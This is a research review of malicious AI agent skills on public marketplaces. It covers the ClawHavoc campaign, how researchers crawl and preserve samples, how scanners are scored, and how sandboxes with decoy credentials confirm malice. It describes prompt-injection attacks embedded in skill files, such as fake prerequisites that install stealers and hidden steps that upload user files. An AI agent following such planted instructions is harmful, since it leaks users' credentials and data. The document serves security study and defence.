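# Collecting real malicious agent skills from public marketplaces for security evaluation

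## Agent skills, their marketplaces and the first malicious campaign

AI agents are programs in which a large language model reads files, runs commands and calls online services on a user's behalf. Agent skills are add-on packages that equip these agents for particular tasks, such as filling in PDF forms or following share prices. Users can download skills from public marketplaces, some of which let almost anyone publish. Since early 2026, attackers have used these marketplaces to spread skills that steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Security researchers collect the malicious skills to measure the threat and to test tools and agents against it.

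Anthropic introduced the skill format in an October 2025 post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. It made the format an open standard that December, and other coding agents, including Cursor and Gemini CLI, now use it.

### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder whose only required file is a text file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of metadata, which must include at least a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The standard does not restrict what the instructions contain. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

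An agent uses a skill in three stages, which the standard's documentation, Agent Skills' *What are skills*, calls discovery, activation and execution. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md into its context, the text available to the model as it works. It then follows the instructions, which may include opening other files or running scripts.

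This staging keeps the context short, but it matters for security because the model can execute code it has never read. Anthropic gives the example of a PDF skill with a Python script that extracts form fields, and notes that Claude can run the script without loading it into context.

An agent runs all code with its own privileges, which can be very broad on a personal computer. OpenClaw, a popular agent that users install on their own machines, can execute shell commands, change files and make network requests. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenClaw skills run code with the agent's full system permissions, so a single malicious skill can reach access keys for online services, cryptocurrency wallets and passwords saved in a browser. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to "treat third-party skills as untrusted code".

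### Why instructions can do harm without code

The obvious way to make a skill malicious is to put a malicious script in it. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, calls this code injection. One of its examples is a calculator skill with a script that opens a remote command line for the attacker. The script is nearly identical to the code of an older malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The attacker changed only the destination address and the wrapping.

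Prompt injection, a term coined by the programmer Simon Willison, refers to text written to make an AI agent act against the wishes of its user or operator. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheet files. Most of its steps are what a user would expect, but the last directs the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. An agent that follows the instructions leaks the user's data, even if the skill folder contains no executable code.

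This works because the agent can already read the file and reach the network, and it treats SKILL.md as guidance on how to use those abilities. The upload step is written in the same form as the legitimate steps before it. Operators can confine a script to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. Jiang and colleagues observe that the only comparable barrier for instructions is the model's choice of which ones to follow, and prompt injection regularly gets past it.

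Attackers can also combine instructions and scripts, and neither part has to look fully malicious by itself. In what Guo and colleagues call a mixed attack, the instructions have the agent prepare a file, which a script then uses to complete the harmful action.

A scanner, an automated tool that examines a skill and returns findings or a verdict, therefore has to examine more than the code. Most skills contain no scripts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026), a study of 238,180 skills, found at least one script in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from its other sources.

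### Marketplaces that host and marketplaces that index

ClawHub stores skill packages and delivers them directly to users. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory instead list skills from other people's repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and their command-line tools fetch the files from there. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on auditing skills with small language models, SkillsMP also indexes public GitHub repositories. Indexing lets a marketplace list many more skills. Holzbauer and colleagues reported 18,412 skills on ClawHub and 86,800 on Skills.sh as of 9 March 2026, and Yang and colleagues later reported over four million skill files on SkillsMP.

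The marketplaces also have different rules for listing skills. When the first attacks came to light, The Hacker News reported that ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old upload skills. Skills.sh had no authentication step of its own. It listed a skill when a user with usage reporting switched on downloaded it using the marketplace's tool. Holzbauer and colleagues describe ClawHub as curating and reviewing uploads, which sounds stricter than OpenClaw's own description of open publishing with an account-age requirement, automated checks and user reports.

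On an indexing marketplace, someone else can gain control of a listed skill's files without any action by the marketplace. If a developer renames a GitHub account and abandons the old name, a stranger can, under some conditions, register that name, recreate the repository and serve different files to everyone who installs the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills, in seven repositories, that were vulnerable to this kind of takeover. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names themselves to keep attackers from taking them. Anyone who collects samples through an indexing marketplace may therefore get different files from those that earlier users installed. A hosting marketplace avoids that problem but controls access completely, and a skill that it blocks may disappear from public view.

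### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first large attack hit ClawHub, and Koi Security, a company that sells tools for vetting third-party software, made it public in February 2026. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, with help from an OpenClaw agent named Alex, audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and reported 341 as malicious, about 12% of the total. Koi published the results in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), a post narrated by the agent. It attributed 335 of the 341 skills to a single campaign (a group of malicious skills that share an operator, a template or infrastructure), which it named ClawHavoc.

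The 335 skills covered attractive subjects and had professional-looking documentation. Many promised cryptocurrency tools for tracking wallets or finding those of other traders. Others offered YouTube summaries, stock quotes, bots for betting markets, or connections to Gmail and Google Calendar. Some had names one typo away from the name of ClawHub's own software. Koi's counts for these categories add up to 345, which is 10 more than the campaign total, so they are best treated as approximate.

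A section headed "Prerequisites" falsely stated that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program, which was actually malware. This fake prerequisite came in two versions. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus software generally can't scan inside, and run the program it contained, a trojan that records keystrokes. Mac users were told to copy a script from a text-sharing site into the Terminal, the Mac's command window. The script displayed an official-looking line while it fetched a second script from the attackers' server, and the second script fetched the final program.

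Koi analysed that program and identified it as Atomic Stealer, an information stealer that criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, messaging sessions, keys to remote servers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The SKILL.md file held a false statement and a link, while the malware itself was hosted outside the skill. It is less clear whom the statement was meant to deceive. Koi describes a person who follows the setup steps, whereas Guo and colleagues describe an agent that mistakes the steps for legitimate guidance and carries them out. They compare the method to a phishing email sent to an AI agent. The same text can deceive both a person and an agent, which makes it hard to classify. Guo and colleagues use a fake prerequisite to illustrate prompt injection, but when describing the skills they collected in the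 wild, they treat fake prerequisites as a separate type and find almost no prompt injection.

Koi counted six malicious skills as outside the campaign. Two were working tools for a betting market, with a backdoor hidden in the search function that ordinary use would trigger. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, including credentials, to an outside address. The other three contained instructions for users to install a fake authentication tool. The Mac version of that tool came from the same server as the ClawHavoc malware, so a researcher who groups skills by infrastructure could reasonably count 338 in the campaign, adding these three to Koi's 335.

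Koi analyzed the malware and listed the skills by name, so its evidence on both is good. It states that Yomtov validated every finding but doesn't describe how. Findings from two other groups also support the campaign's existence. The Hacker News noted that the research group OpenSourceMalware had also flagged it, and The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* relays a finding by the scanning service VirusTotal that a single account had published more than 300 infected skills. Later counts of ClawHavoc skills are higher, reaching nearly 1,200 in the survey by Jiang and colleagues.

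ClawHub responded by adding automatic scanning and a button for reporting skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked.

### Wild samples and constructed samples

The ClawHavoc skills are wild samples, meaning that someone outside the study published them on a marketplace or sharing site. A constructed sample is a malicious skill that researchers wrote or generated for a test. The kind a researcher needs depends on the research question.

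Only samples collected in the wild can show how large the threat is, and the measured rate varies greatly with where and when they are collected. Koi's 12% describes one marketplace during an attack. According to Yang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, a set now known as MalWild. That rate is 0.16%, about 75 times lower than Koi's. Both figures may be too low even for the place and time they cover, because marketplaces delete malicious skills when they find them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, acknowledges this survivorship bias in its own data.

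Researchers testing scanners want both wild and constructed samples. Wild samples show whether a scanner catches what attackers publish, but they are scarce and often near-copies of one another. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 of them, judged the range of attacks too narrow, and generated 3,214 more samples to cover attack types that were rare among the wild ones. Constructed samples are limited to the attacks their makers thought of and the places they thought to put them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) argues that benchmarks built from constructed samples understate how hard it is to detect malicious skills in the wild.

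Constructed samples are better suited to testing whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction or refuse it. A skill found in the wild may depend on a server that its operator has since switched off, and if the server is still running, the test involves live malware. With a constructed skill, the researcher can send the stolen data to a harmless address and run the same task with and without the malicious step. Skill-Inject, one of several agent benchmarks that *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) cites, measures how vulnerable agents are to attacks in skill files.

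The concern behind all these choices is ecological validity, the degree to which results on a test set hold for the attacks and ordinary skills found in actual use. Using malicious skills found in the wild helps but doesn't guarantee it. A scanner that recognised only ClawHavoc's fake helper program would catch 335 of Koi's 341 skills (98%), but would miss a new campaign that didn't use that program. The benign skills in a test set matter just as much. Many benign skills need to read credentials or send data to an online service to do their task, and a test set without them makes a scanner look better at telling benign skills from malicious ones than it is.

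### Measuring a scanner

To score a scanner, researchers compare its verdicts with the ground truth, the labels that they treat as correct. Four measures are standard. Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of the two is low:

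$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A hypothetical scanner flags 90% of malicious skills and 30% of benign ones. The table shows its results on a test set with 100 skills of each kind, then on a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of which are malicious.

| Measure | Test set | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 / 100 = 0.90 | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
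| False-positive rate | 30 / 100 = 0.30 | 2,970 / 9,900 = 0.30 |
| Precision | 90 / 120 = 0.75 | 90 / 3,060 = 0.03 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The scanner is the same in both columns, but its precision is much lower on the marketplace. Benign skills vastly outnumber malicious ones there, so wrongly flagging 30% of the benign skills produces many false alarms. Many test sets hold roughly equal numbers of benign and malicious skills, so their precision and F1 figures do not apply to a marketplace.

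A scanner can have high precision and still miss most malicious skills. Yang and colleagues tested ClawHub's in-house rule-based scanner on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. It flagged none of the benign skills, for a precision of 1.0, but only 66 of the malicious ones, for a recall of 0.07 and an F1 of 0.14.

Recall is the hardest of the four to establish outside a prepared test set, because it depends on the total number of malicious skills, including any that nobody has found. Yomtov's validation of the 341 skills helps assess the precision of Koi's audit, but measuring its recall would also require knowing how many of the other 2,516 skills on ClawHub were malicious.

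## Collecting, keeping and sharing marketplace samples

To count the malicious skills on a marketplace, researchers first need a copy of its skills. They make one with a crawler, a program that requests the site's listings and saves the replies. A listing often gives only a skill's name, description and location, so the crawler first builds a list of skills and then fetches the files for each one.

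### Listing the skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the crawl behind MalWild, the set of 157 confirmed malicious skills. When they ran it in January 2026, no agent vendor kept an official register of all skills. They chose skills.rest and SkillsMP because these were the largest sites that index skills from public GitHub repositories.

The skills.rest API returns the catalogue in pages. At 100 repositories per request, the researchers needed about two dozen requests to cover all 2,337 repositories, which contained 25,187 skills. For SkillsMP, they queried the site's search API with alphabetic prefixes, working through the alphabet to list 73,193 skills from 8,909 repositories. The crawler sent one request per second and did not access private repositories.

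A crawler that finds skills through searches, instead of paging through a catalogue, has no clear sign that it has found them all. It can miss skills if the site cuts long result lists short, or if a name starts with a digit or a non-Latin character. Comparing the number of skills collected with the total the site advertises gives a rough check.

Liu and colleagues state that their crawl, which collected 98,380 skills, did not reach private repositories, public ones that neither site had indexed, or skills that people share directly or use inside companies. They also excluded the official collections that agent vendors curate, and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a different way of connecting agents to tools. They did not collect skills from ClawHub either, so the 157 malicious skills in MalWild and the 341 that Koi reported a month later come from different marketplaces.

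Some skills appear on no marketplace. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for these on GitHub for *Malicious Or Not*, a preprint of their study of 238,180 skills. GitHub's search interface returns at most 1,000 results, so they worked from GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site. Starting with October 2025, when Anthropic introduced skills, they used keywords to pick out 546,512 repositories that might contain skills, then copied these repositories and looked for SKILL.md files. This method could miss a repository with an uninformative title.

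### Fetching and recording the files

Fetching skills is easiest on a marketplace that hosts its own packages. Holzbauer and colleagues listed 16,755 skills on ClawHub and downloaded every one through its API. On an indexing marketplace, the crawler has to follow each listing to GitHub, and the listing may be out of date. The researchers found that 21,800 listed skills were no longer in their listed repositories. They also found that 3,991 repositories behind Skills.sh listings no longer existed and 188 had become private or required a login. The crawl omitted one large collection on SkillsDirectory and so missed another 13,304 skills. The researchers obtained files for 125,928 of 157,191 skills from Skills.sh and 17,611 of 32,896 from SkillsDirectory.

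They also allowed only two minutes to copy each repository and 200 megabytes for each skill's folder, so very large packages are missing from the data. They made shallow clones, which contain a repository's current files without its full history. This saves a lot of time and storage, but the copies can't show whether a skill was different a month earlier.

Each saved package needs a record of at least the marketplace, the skill's identifier there, the publisher, the version and the time of download. For a skill on GitHub, the version is a commit, which is a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. The publisher's name helps researchers group skills into campaigns. The version and download time let them check that a scanner and a human reviewer examined the same files.

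The last part of the record is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files that in practice changes if even one character changes. Holzbauer and colleagues hashed each complete skill package and kept one copy of each distinct package. This removes exact copies but not near-copies, which are a bigger problem for malicious skills than for most others.

### The main crawls

Other crawls differ in how many marketplaces they cover. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, collected skills from seven marketplaces to test a detector of the same name. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* draws on three. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, took a snapshot of ClawHub alone.

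| Study | Date of crawl | Sources | Skills | How the total arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 98,380 | Sum of the two sites' counts |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Early 2026 | ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory, GitHub | 238,180 | Distinct packages across all sources |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | ClawHub, SkillsDirectory, Skills.sh, SkillsLLM, SkillsMP, Smithery, skills.rest | 150,108 | 164,778 entries before removal of duplicates |
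| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 2026 | LobeHub, ClawHub, Skills.sh | 134,934 | Sum of the three sites' counts |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April 2026 | ClawHub | 66,157 | Publicly available skills in one snapshot |

The five totals sum to 687,759, but this figure counts many skills several times because four of the crawls include ClawHub and three include Skills.sh.

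Crawls of different marketplaces overlap too, because the indexing sites point to many of the same GitHub repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues' downloads add up to 296,389 packages, of which 238,180 were distinct. The 17,611 packages from SkillsDirectory added only 3,923 that had not already come from ClawHub or Skills.sh. Liu and colleagues' total may also include some duplicates, because it simply adds the counts from two sites that both index GitHub.

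The crawls also differ in which skills they include as part of a marketplace. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 55,366 skills listed on Skills.sh, then collected another 77,456 that they found in the same repositories. A crawler that follows only the listings would collect far fewer skills.

Counts of ClawHub's skills differ similarly. Holzbauer and colleagues report 18,412 on 9 March 2026, while Wang and colleagues write that ClawHub "had hosted over 30K skills" as of that month. The second figure may be higher because it includes skills that had since disappeared. Wang and colleagues cite both the live site and a GitHub archive of it for the 37,858 ClawHub skills in their crawl.

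Even a large crawl can include only a small share of a marketplace's skills. Wang and colleagues report that SkillsMP had collected over 546,000 skills by March 2026, but their dataset has 11,064 from that site, about 2%. Liu and colleagues had taken more than six times as many from it in January. The attention study has 2,512 skills from Skills.sh, and its detector flagged none of them. That result is weak evidence about a marketplace for which Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded more than 125,000 skills.

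Marketplace growth adds to the difficulty. When Liu and colleagues updated their count later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January, which works out to roughly 1.24 million. The 0.16% rate of malicious skills in the January crawl therefore describes a much smaller collection than the one users later searched.

### Published threat reports

Researchers can also start from attacks that security companies have already made public. A report such as Koi's names the malicious skills, but researchers still have to find the files.

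To build the malicious half of their test set, Wang and colleagues gathered public reports of attacks on ClawHub and looked for the skills involved. Many were no longer on the marketplace, but its GitHub archive kept earlier versions in its commit history, from which the researchers recovered 597 malicious samples. After they removed files with identical hashes, 100 remained.

Threat reports save work because someone has already investigated the skills, but they tend to cover attacks large or obvious enough for a company to notice and write about. A collection built from them is good for testing whether a scanner catches known campaigns. It can't show how common malicious skills are, because nobody examined a defined set of skills to produce it.

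Figures from these reports also change as other papers repeat them. Snyk, a software-security company, examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills and at least one critical issue in 534, and confirmed malicious payloads in 76. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk for "1,467 malicious payloads in ClawHub". By Zhao and colleagues' account, the 1,467 are all the skills with any security issue, about 19 times the number with confirmed malicious payloads, and they come from both marketplaces.

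### Conflicting counts of ClawHavoc

Published counts connected with ClawHavoc range from Koi's 335 to nearly 1,200. Zhao and colleagues cite later reports that Koi's total of 341 malicious skills on ClawHub rose to more than 824, while the marketplace grew from 2,857 skills to over 10,700. SlowMist, a blockchain-security company, reported 472, and Antiy, a Chinese antivirus company, reported 1,184, close to the "nearly 1,200" in the survey by Jiang and colleagues.

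The number of malicious skills on ClawHub rose from 341 to 824, but their share of the marketplace fell from about 12% to about 8% (calculated). Both counts cover all malicious skills there, so neither is strictly a count of one campaign.

The unit of counting can make an even larger difference. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 samples if every upload counts, or 100 if identical packages count once. The count also depends on whether it covers only the skills online on a given day or everything that attackers ever uploaded, and on whether analysts define the campaign by shared servers, shared wording or publisher account.

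For these reasons, the published figures don't show one campaign growing from 341 skills to 1,184. To compare two figures, a researcher would need the list of skills behind each, with dates and hashes, and would have to apply the same rule for which skills to count. When a company publishes only a total, outsiders can't make that comparison.

### How samples disappear

Malicious skills can disappear quickly once someone reports them. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 in their ClawHub snapshot of 20 April, using a detector followed by manual review. When they searched for them again through ClawHub's official API on 15 July, only 23 were still identifiable, 19 labelled "malicious" and four labelled "suspicious". A researcher who began collecting from the live registry in July would have found fewer than 4% of the confirmed skills.

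The skills that remained were not a random sample. Two publisher accounts had supplied 552 of the 627 skills, and all 552 were gone. Of the 75 skills from other publishers, 23 (31%) remained. Researchers who collected from ClawHub late would therefore find none of the mass uploads that dominated in April, and it would look to them as if attacks came mostly from small publishers.

Samples on GitHub disappear as well. Wang and colleagues tried to retrieve the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed, but many of the repositories were no longer available, and they obtained only 57. They ran Liu and colleagues' published detection pipeline on those 57, and it detected six. Wang and colleagues do not establish why. The files might have changed since January, the attackers' servers might have gone offline, or the pipeline might give different results when other people run it. A later researcher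 may therefore be unable to reproduce the original finding even if the repository still exists.

Wang and colleagues left all 57 out of their test set. Besides the poor detection result, they considered the repositories too large to check by hand, and thought it unfair to test Liu and colleagues' tool on samples it had helped to find. Zhao and colleagues later tried to combine Wang and colleagues' 100 samples with Liu and colleagues' 157 records. After they removed duplicates and samples they could not access, 117 of the 257 were left. If those included all 100 of Wang and colleagues' samples, Liu and colleagues' records added only 17.

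Researchers who study malware in older software repositories could recover some samples from mirrors, servers that keep copies of a repository's contents. Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, identified 339 malicious packages across PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the public repositories for Python, JavaScript and Ruby software. Wenbo Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code in PyPI Ecosystem*, analysed 4,669 malicious packages and found that over 72% remained on mirrors after their discovery. These copies gave researchers another source of samples, but users could still download the malware.

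ClawHub's archive on GitHub serves a similar purpose for skills, and Wang and colleagues relied on it for their test set. An indexing marketplace may have no such archive, so if a developer deletes a repository, only the listing may remain. The collector therefore has to save the files on the first visit.

### How skills change after a review

A skill can also change while it stays online. Most simply, its publisher can release a clean version, wait until a marketplace has reviewed it, and then add the malicious part in an update. In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported on cloned skills that became malicious after a clean review. A crawler that visited such a skill before the update would have stored a harmless package, which a researcher might have used as a benign example.

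Someone other than the publisher can change a skill if the publisher's abandoned GitHub account name becomes available. Holzbauer and colleagues tested for this without taking over any skills. They registered the abandoned names and entered each old repository's name to see whether GitHub would let them recreate it, but they didn't create the repositories, so GitHub's existing redirects kept working for users.

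The test found 77 exposed skills on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The Skills.sh ones had a median of 25 downloads, so most had few users, but one of the SkillsDirectory repositories had 159 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The total of 121 is probably too low, because the researchers checked only repositories with five or more stars. They set this limit because GitHub accounts have to be registered by hand. They advised the marketplaces to distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

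The third kind of change leaves the skill's own files untouched. In Liu and colleagues' data, 118 of the 157 malicious skills (75%) download code from an outside server and run it. Whoever controls the server can replace that code at any time, and the package's hash will stay the same. To preserve the attack, a collector also has to save whatever the server delivered and record when it was delivered.

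Repeated crawls can reveal these changes, which a single snapshot can't. Comparing hashes reduces the work, because reviewers need to look again only at packages whose hash is new. More frequent crawls will also catch more of the skills that would otherwise appear and disappear between visits. Skills that fetch outside code need a separate check, since that code can change while the package's hash stays the same. The attention study only warns that marketplace contents may have changed since its crawl, which is accurate but leaves anyone using its data to check for changes.

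### Storing samples and reporting them

A collection of malicious skills contains working malware. Liu and colleagues kept the raw files in internal storage that only their team could open, and ran them only on isolated machines. Their paper uses rewritten code fragments instead of working attacks, and leaves out the attackers' live addresses.

Researchers who find a malicious skill also have to report it, because users can install it until the marketplace removes it. Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills before publication. The marketplaces had removed 147 by the time the researchers submitted the paper, and eventually removed or stopped listing the rest. Because takedowns also remove the public copy of the evidence, researchers need to save the files and their records before they send the report.

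A crawler can collect personal data that nobody intended to publish. While writing their crawler, Holzbauer and colleagues discovered that ClawHub's API returned the email address attached to each publisher's GitHub account. ClawHub's website doesn't show these addresses, and GitHub profiles don't show them by default. The addresses could help link several accounts to one attacker, but almost all of them belonged to ordinary developers. Anyone who archives raw API responses should remove such fields before sharing the data.

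### What researchers release

Liu and colleagues openly share the labels for each confirmed skill, the crawler, the detection rules and the analysis scripts, but researchers must apply for the full malicious samples. Applicants must give an institutional affiliation with an academic or industry security email address, describe their intended research, promise not to pass the files on, and acknowledge which skills the marketplaces have removed. The team reviews each request and grants access through a link that expires.

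The restrictions keep the dataset from becoming a convenient source of malware, but they also make the work harder to check. A researcher without an institution may not qualify, and access lasts only as long as someone on the team answers requests. Because recipients promise not to pass the files on, another group that uses the samples in a new benchmark can't include them in its own release, so anyone who wants to repeat its tests must apply to Liu and colleagues separately.

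Readers can recalculate the study's statistics from the open labels, but they need the skill files to judge whether a label is right. Liu and colleagues do not distribute the full snapshot of 98,380 skills or the 4,287 candidates that their first filter flagged, partly because releasing the candidates widely could spread malware. They suggest that others rerun the open crawler code to obtain a "comparable, freshly-collected" set. However, 12.6 times as many skills are now online and the confirmed malicious ones are gone, so a new run tests the method on different material and can't show whether the original crawl missed something.

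Other groups release more. Zhao and colleagues put their detector, test sets and results in a public repository, and they name the three accounts that published most of the malicious skills. The attention study releases more than 200 skills, both malicious and benign, with the reviewers' labels. Open release lets anyone inspect a disputed case, but it also makes harmful files easier to obtain. Access to data is a problem in this field. Holzbauer and colleagues could not find the labelled datasets that several earlier studies, including *Agent Skills in the Wild*, had promised, so they could not compare methods on the same skills.

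Liu and colleagues also withhold repository addresses and replace publishers' names with codes, mainly because a wrong accusation could damage an honest developer, especially one who maintains security-testing tools that resemble malware. Zhao and colleagues take that risk by naming accounts, which allows other researchers to search their own collections for the same publishers. Because Liu and colleagues use codes, nobody outside their team can tell whether a publisher in their data also appears in someone else's.

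At least one of the 157 wild samples may be a research demonstration. Liu and colleagues describe a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that tell the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploads the user's file. Zhao and colleagues analyse a presentation skill with the same kind of added step and a script of the same name. They call it a real-world skill, but they cite a GitHub repository whose name suggests a set of prompt-injection demonstrations. If the two skills are the same, researchers probably wrote the sample to illustrate an attack, and SkillsMP indexed it along with other public repositories. The open labels give the sample's code and attack type but not its publisher, so a reader would have to apply for the sample to find out.

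## Confirming malicious behaviour in a sandbox

A skill that reads passwords and contacts an outside server could be a password manager or a password thief, and its files alone may not show which. Some researchers therefore run suspicious skills in a sandbox and record what happens. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a version of the MalWild paper with a different title, describes using this method to narrow the 98,380 skills in its crawl to 157 confirmed malicious ones. Security companies use it too. Zenity (2026) credits its AI Total service, which runs skills in a contained environment, with exposing dozens of malicious skills that evade static detection, which examines files without running them.

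| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from skills.rest and SkillsMP | 98,380 | |
| Candidates after the first filter | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Candidates with a runtime indicator | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed malicious after manual review | 157 | 20.6% |

After two rounds of automated filtering, human reviewers rejected 605 of the 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously. The quality of the labels on the remaining 157 therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement.

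### The first filter

Liu and colleagues searched each skill's SKILL.md and scripts for 14 patterns, which they grouped by the phase of an attack.

| Phase | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Listing files in sensitive folders; scanning the network |
| Credential access | Collecting keys and passwords from environment variables; opening files that hold credentials |
| Execution | Running arbitrary system commands; downloading and running a script |
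| Evasion | Obfuscated code; hidden instructions |
| Exfiltration | Sending data to an outside server; leaking data through code that the skill executes |
| Impact | Overriding instructions; manipulating the agent's behaviour; requesting excessive permissions; gaining higher privileges |

For code, they used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. One matches code that reads an environment variable with a word such as "key", "token" or "password" in its name. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and developers commonly keep access keys there, so many legitimate skills match. The pattern for hidden instructions, in the simplified form shown in the paper, matches any HTML comment. The one for behaviour manipulation matches words such as "always" or "must" followed by "run" or "execute", which ordinary instructions could easily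 contain.

The complete rules are probably stricter than the printed ones, since they flagged only 4.4% of skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, an earlier study with the same first author, flagged 26.1% of its skills as potentially risky, but it looked for vulnerabilities in general, including accidental ones. The difference still gives some idea of how much the number of candidates depends on the rules.

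Regular expressions work poorly on prose because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways. The researchers therefore also used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, to check the SKILL.md files for three things: attempts to override the user's or system's instructions, directives hidden in places such as comments or invisible characters, and coercive language meant to steer the agent towards unsafe actions. For each, the model had to answer yes or no and give its evidence. The prompt includes the skill's text directly, so the model is open to the same kind of manipulation it is supposed to detect.

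The project's public code repository, protectskills' *MaliciousAgentSkillsBench*, lists the model's part in triage as optional. Running the pipeline without the model may produce a different set of candidates, which may partly explain why Wang and colleagues got poor results when they ran the pipeline.

Two of the authors defined the patterns after inspecting known malicious behaviour in public repositories and a pilot sample of 200 skills. They kept patterns that appeared in documented incidents or matched a list of agent risks from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. One incident they name is an espionage campaign that used malicious Model Context Protocol servers, according to a note in their reference list. The other is a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks of how a skill could deliver ransomware. Neither seems to have been a criminal attack through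 a marketplace skill, so the authors were partly anticipating what such attacks would look like.

They argue that the patterns do not make the dataset circular, because a match only sends a skill to the sandbox, and the evidence of maliciousness comes later. This is a good answer to the worry that they labelled every match as malicious. But skills that matched no pattern never reached the sandbox, so the 157 skills can include only the kinds of attack the filter was built to find.

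The filter set aside 94,093 skills as likely benign. The closest check on them was a sample of 150 that the authors drew for a test set. Two researchers read the code of each skill and ran it, and they replaced 12 skills on which they disagreed. Even if all of the roughly 162 skills they examined were benign, the true rate of malicious skills could be as high as about 1.9% at the 95% confidence level, or more than 1,700 of the 94,093 (calculated). Nobody has shown that there are so many, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

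### Running the candidates

The researchers ran all 4,287 candidates in Docker containers, which are isolated environments that share the host computer's operating-system core. Each container had Linux, Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and 2 GB of memory. Monitoring tools recorded network traffic, file access and system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system).

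The containers also held decoy credentials, which were fake access keys placed where a malicious skill would look for real ones. Their names followed common conventions, such as starting with "AWS" or "TOKEN". A decoy gives no access to anything, so stealing one does no harm. If one appears in outgoing traffic, that shows the skill read it and tried to send it away.

A transmitted decoy credential does not by itself prove theft. A benign weather skill might read a variable that appears to contain its access key and send the contents to the weather service, as its documentation says. The reviewer has to check where the key went and whether the user would have expected that. Decoy credentials also don't detect skills that steal something else, such as a user's spreadsheet, although an unexpected connection might still reveal them.

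The researchers ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, using the entry points named in its documentation. GPT-5.2 wrote the inputs from the skill's name, description and entry points, producing a typical request, an unusual one and an adversarial one.

Four kinds of behaviour sent a skill to manual review:

- It transmitted decoy credentials to an outside address.
- It connected to a domain missing from its documentation, or sent data unexpectedly.
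- It decoded and ran hidden code.
- It unexpectedly used administrator privileges.

Of the 4,287 candidates, 762 did at least one of these things. The other 3,525 did none.

For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues did not forward traffic to attackers' servers or interact with the legitimate services that skills referred to. If a skill tried to download its malware, the monitors would therefore have recorded the attempt but not the malware. This limitation affects the 118 of 157 confirmed skills that download and run outside code. An ordinary installer may make the same kind of request, so reviewers would have had to judge these skills by the address, the surrounding text and the rest of the code.

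Encryption also makes decoy keys harder to detect, because a recording of an encrypted connection shows its destination and size but not its contents. To see a decoy key inside one, researchers usually need to intercept the connection with their own server or capture the data before the program encrypts it. The paper's list of monitoring tools includes neither method, so it is unclear how decoys sent over encrypted connections were recognised.

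The researchers stopped execution after 60 seconds and recorded network traffic for another ten. Testing thousands of programs requires a time limit, but an attack can easily outlast it. The researchers acknowledge that they would miss attacks that wait for a certain date, need a user to respond, run only on production systems, or stay inactive when they detect a sandbox.

Longer runs would probably have been practical for at least some of the candidates. The server had 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory, enough for 64 containers at once with plenty of memory to spare. At that rate, running every candidate for a full five minutes would have taken less than six hours, and runs ten times as long would have taken about 56 hours (calculated). For comparison, the complete pipeline took about 72 hours.

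### Attacks made only of instructions

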